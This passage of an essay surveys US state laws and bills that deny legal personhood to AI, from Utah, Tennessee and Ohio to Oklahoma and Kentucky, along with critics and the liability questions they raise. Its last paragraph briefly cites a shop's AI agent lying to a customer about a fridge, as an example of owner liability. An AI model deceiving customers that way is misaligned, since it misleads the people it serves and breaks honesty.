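Utah's version, the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), took effect in May 2024 and forbids any governmental entity to grant legal personhood to AI or recognize AI as having it. The ban also covers plants, weather and astronomical objects. Another section of the Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood in terms of "legal rights and obligations". Since criminal courts enforce obligations, Utah seems to have ruled out AI defendants as well as AI rights.

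Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a shorter law, which excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person", according to *HB 849* (2025) on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of such measures in twelve states, counts North Dakota's 2023 law as a fourth ban. Liebman reports more exactly that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving a general definition of "person".

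The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further than any of these laws. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". They could not marry, own property or manage a company. An AI system would be incapable of "bearing liability in its own right", so its owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused, and developers would be liable for defects. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives contains the same declaration about sentience. The Ohio bill has been in committee since September 2025. In November, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules before the session's December deadline.

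Sponsors of bills against AI personhood often say they want to stop companies from blaming their software. In Oklahoma, Representative Maynard gave the example of a self-driving car that crashes, as Kiowa County Press reported in *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. The state's House passed his bill by 94 votes to 2, but BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) records that it died in May 2026. In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a similar bill, which would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

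Critics doubt that the bans will help. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, and that a ban doesn't make companies more accountable. This is a fair criticism of Tennessee's law, which changes a definition and leaves open who must pay, but it fits Ohio's bill less well, because that bill names the people who would be responsible. The survey's argument about sentience is stronger, since a legislature can decide whom a court may convict but can't affect whether a machine feels anything. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that such laws close the question permanently, which is too strong, since legislatures can repeal them.

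Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that giving AI systems personhood would be unjustified and disastrous. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious system might have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because the leading systems increasingly work as swarms. Swarms would also make prosecution difficult. If a thousand copies of a model each did a small part of a fraud, it is unclear which copy, or what combination of copies, would be the defendant.

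A psychopath on trial is a legal person and has to persuade the court that he is not responsible for his actions. Under the laws of Idaho, Utah and Tennessee, an AI system is apparently not a legal person, so a court would not consider whether it is responsible, even if it understood morality perfectly. Under Ohio's bill, calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not, on its own, reduce the liability of its owner or developer. The shop that sold Rosa her fridge, for example, could not defend itself by showing how well its agent explains why lying to customers is wrong.
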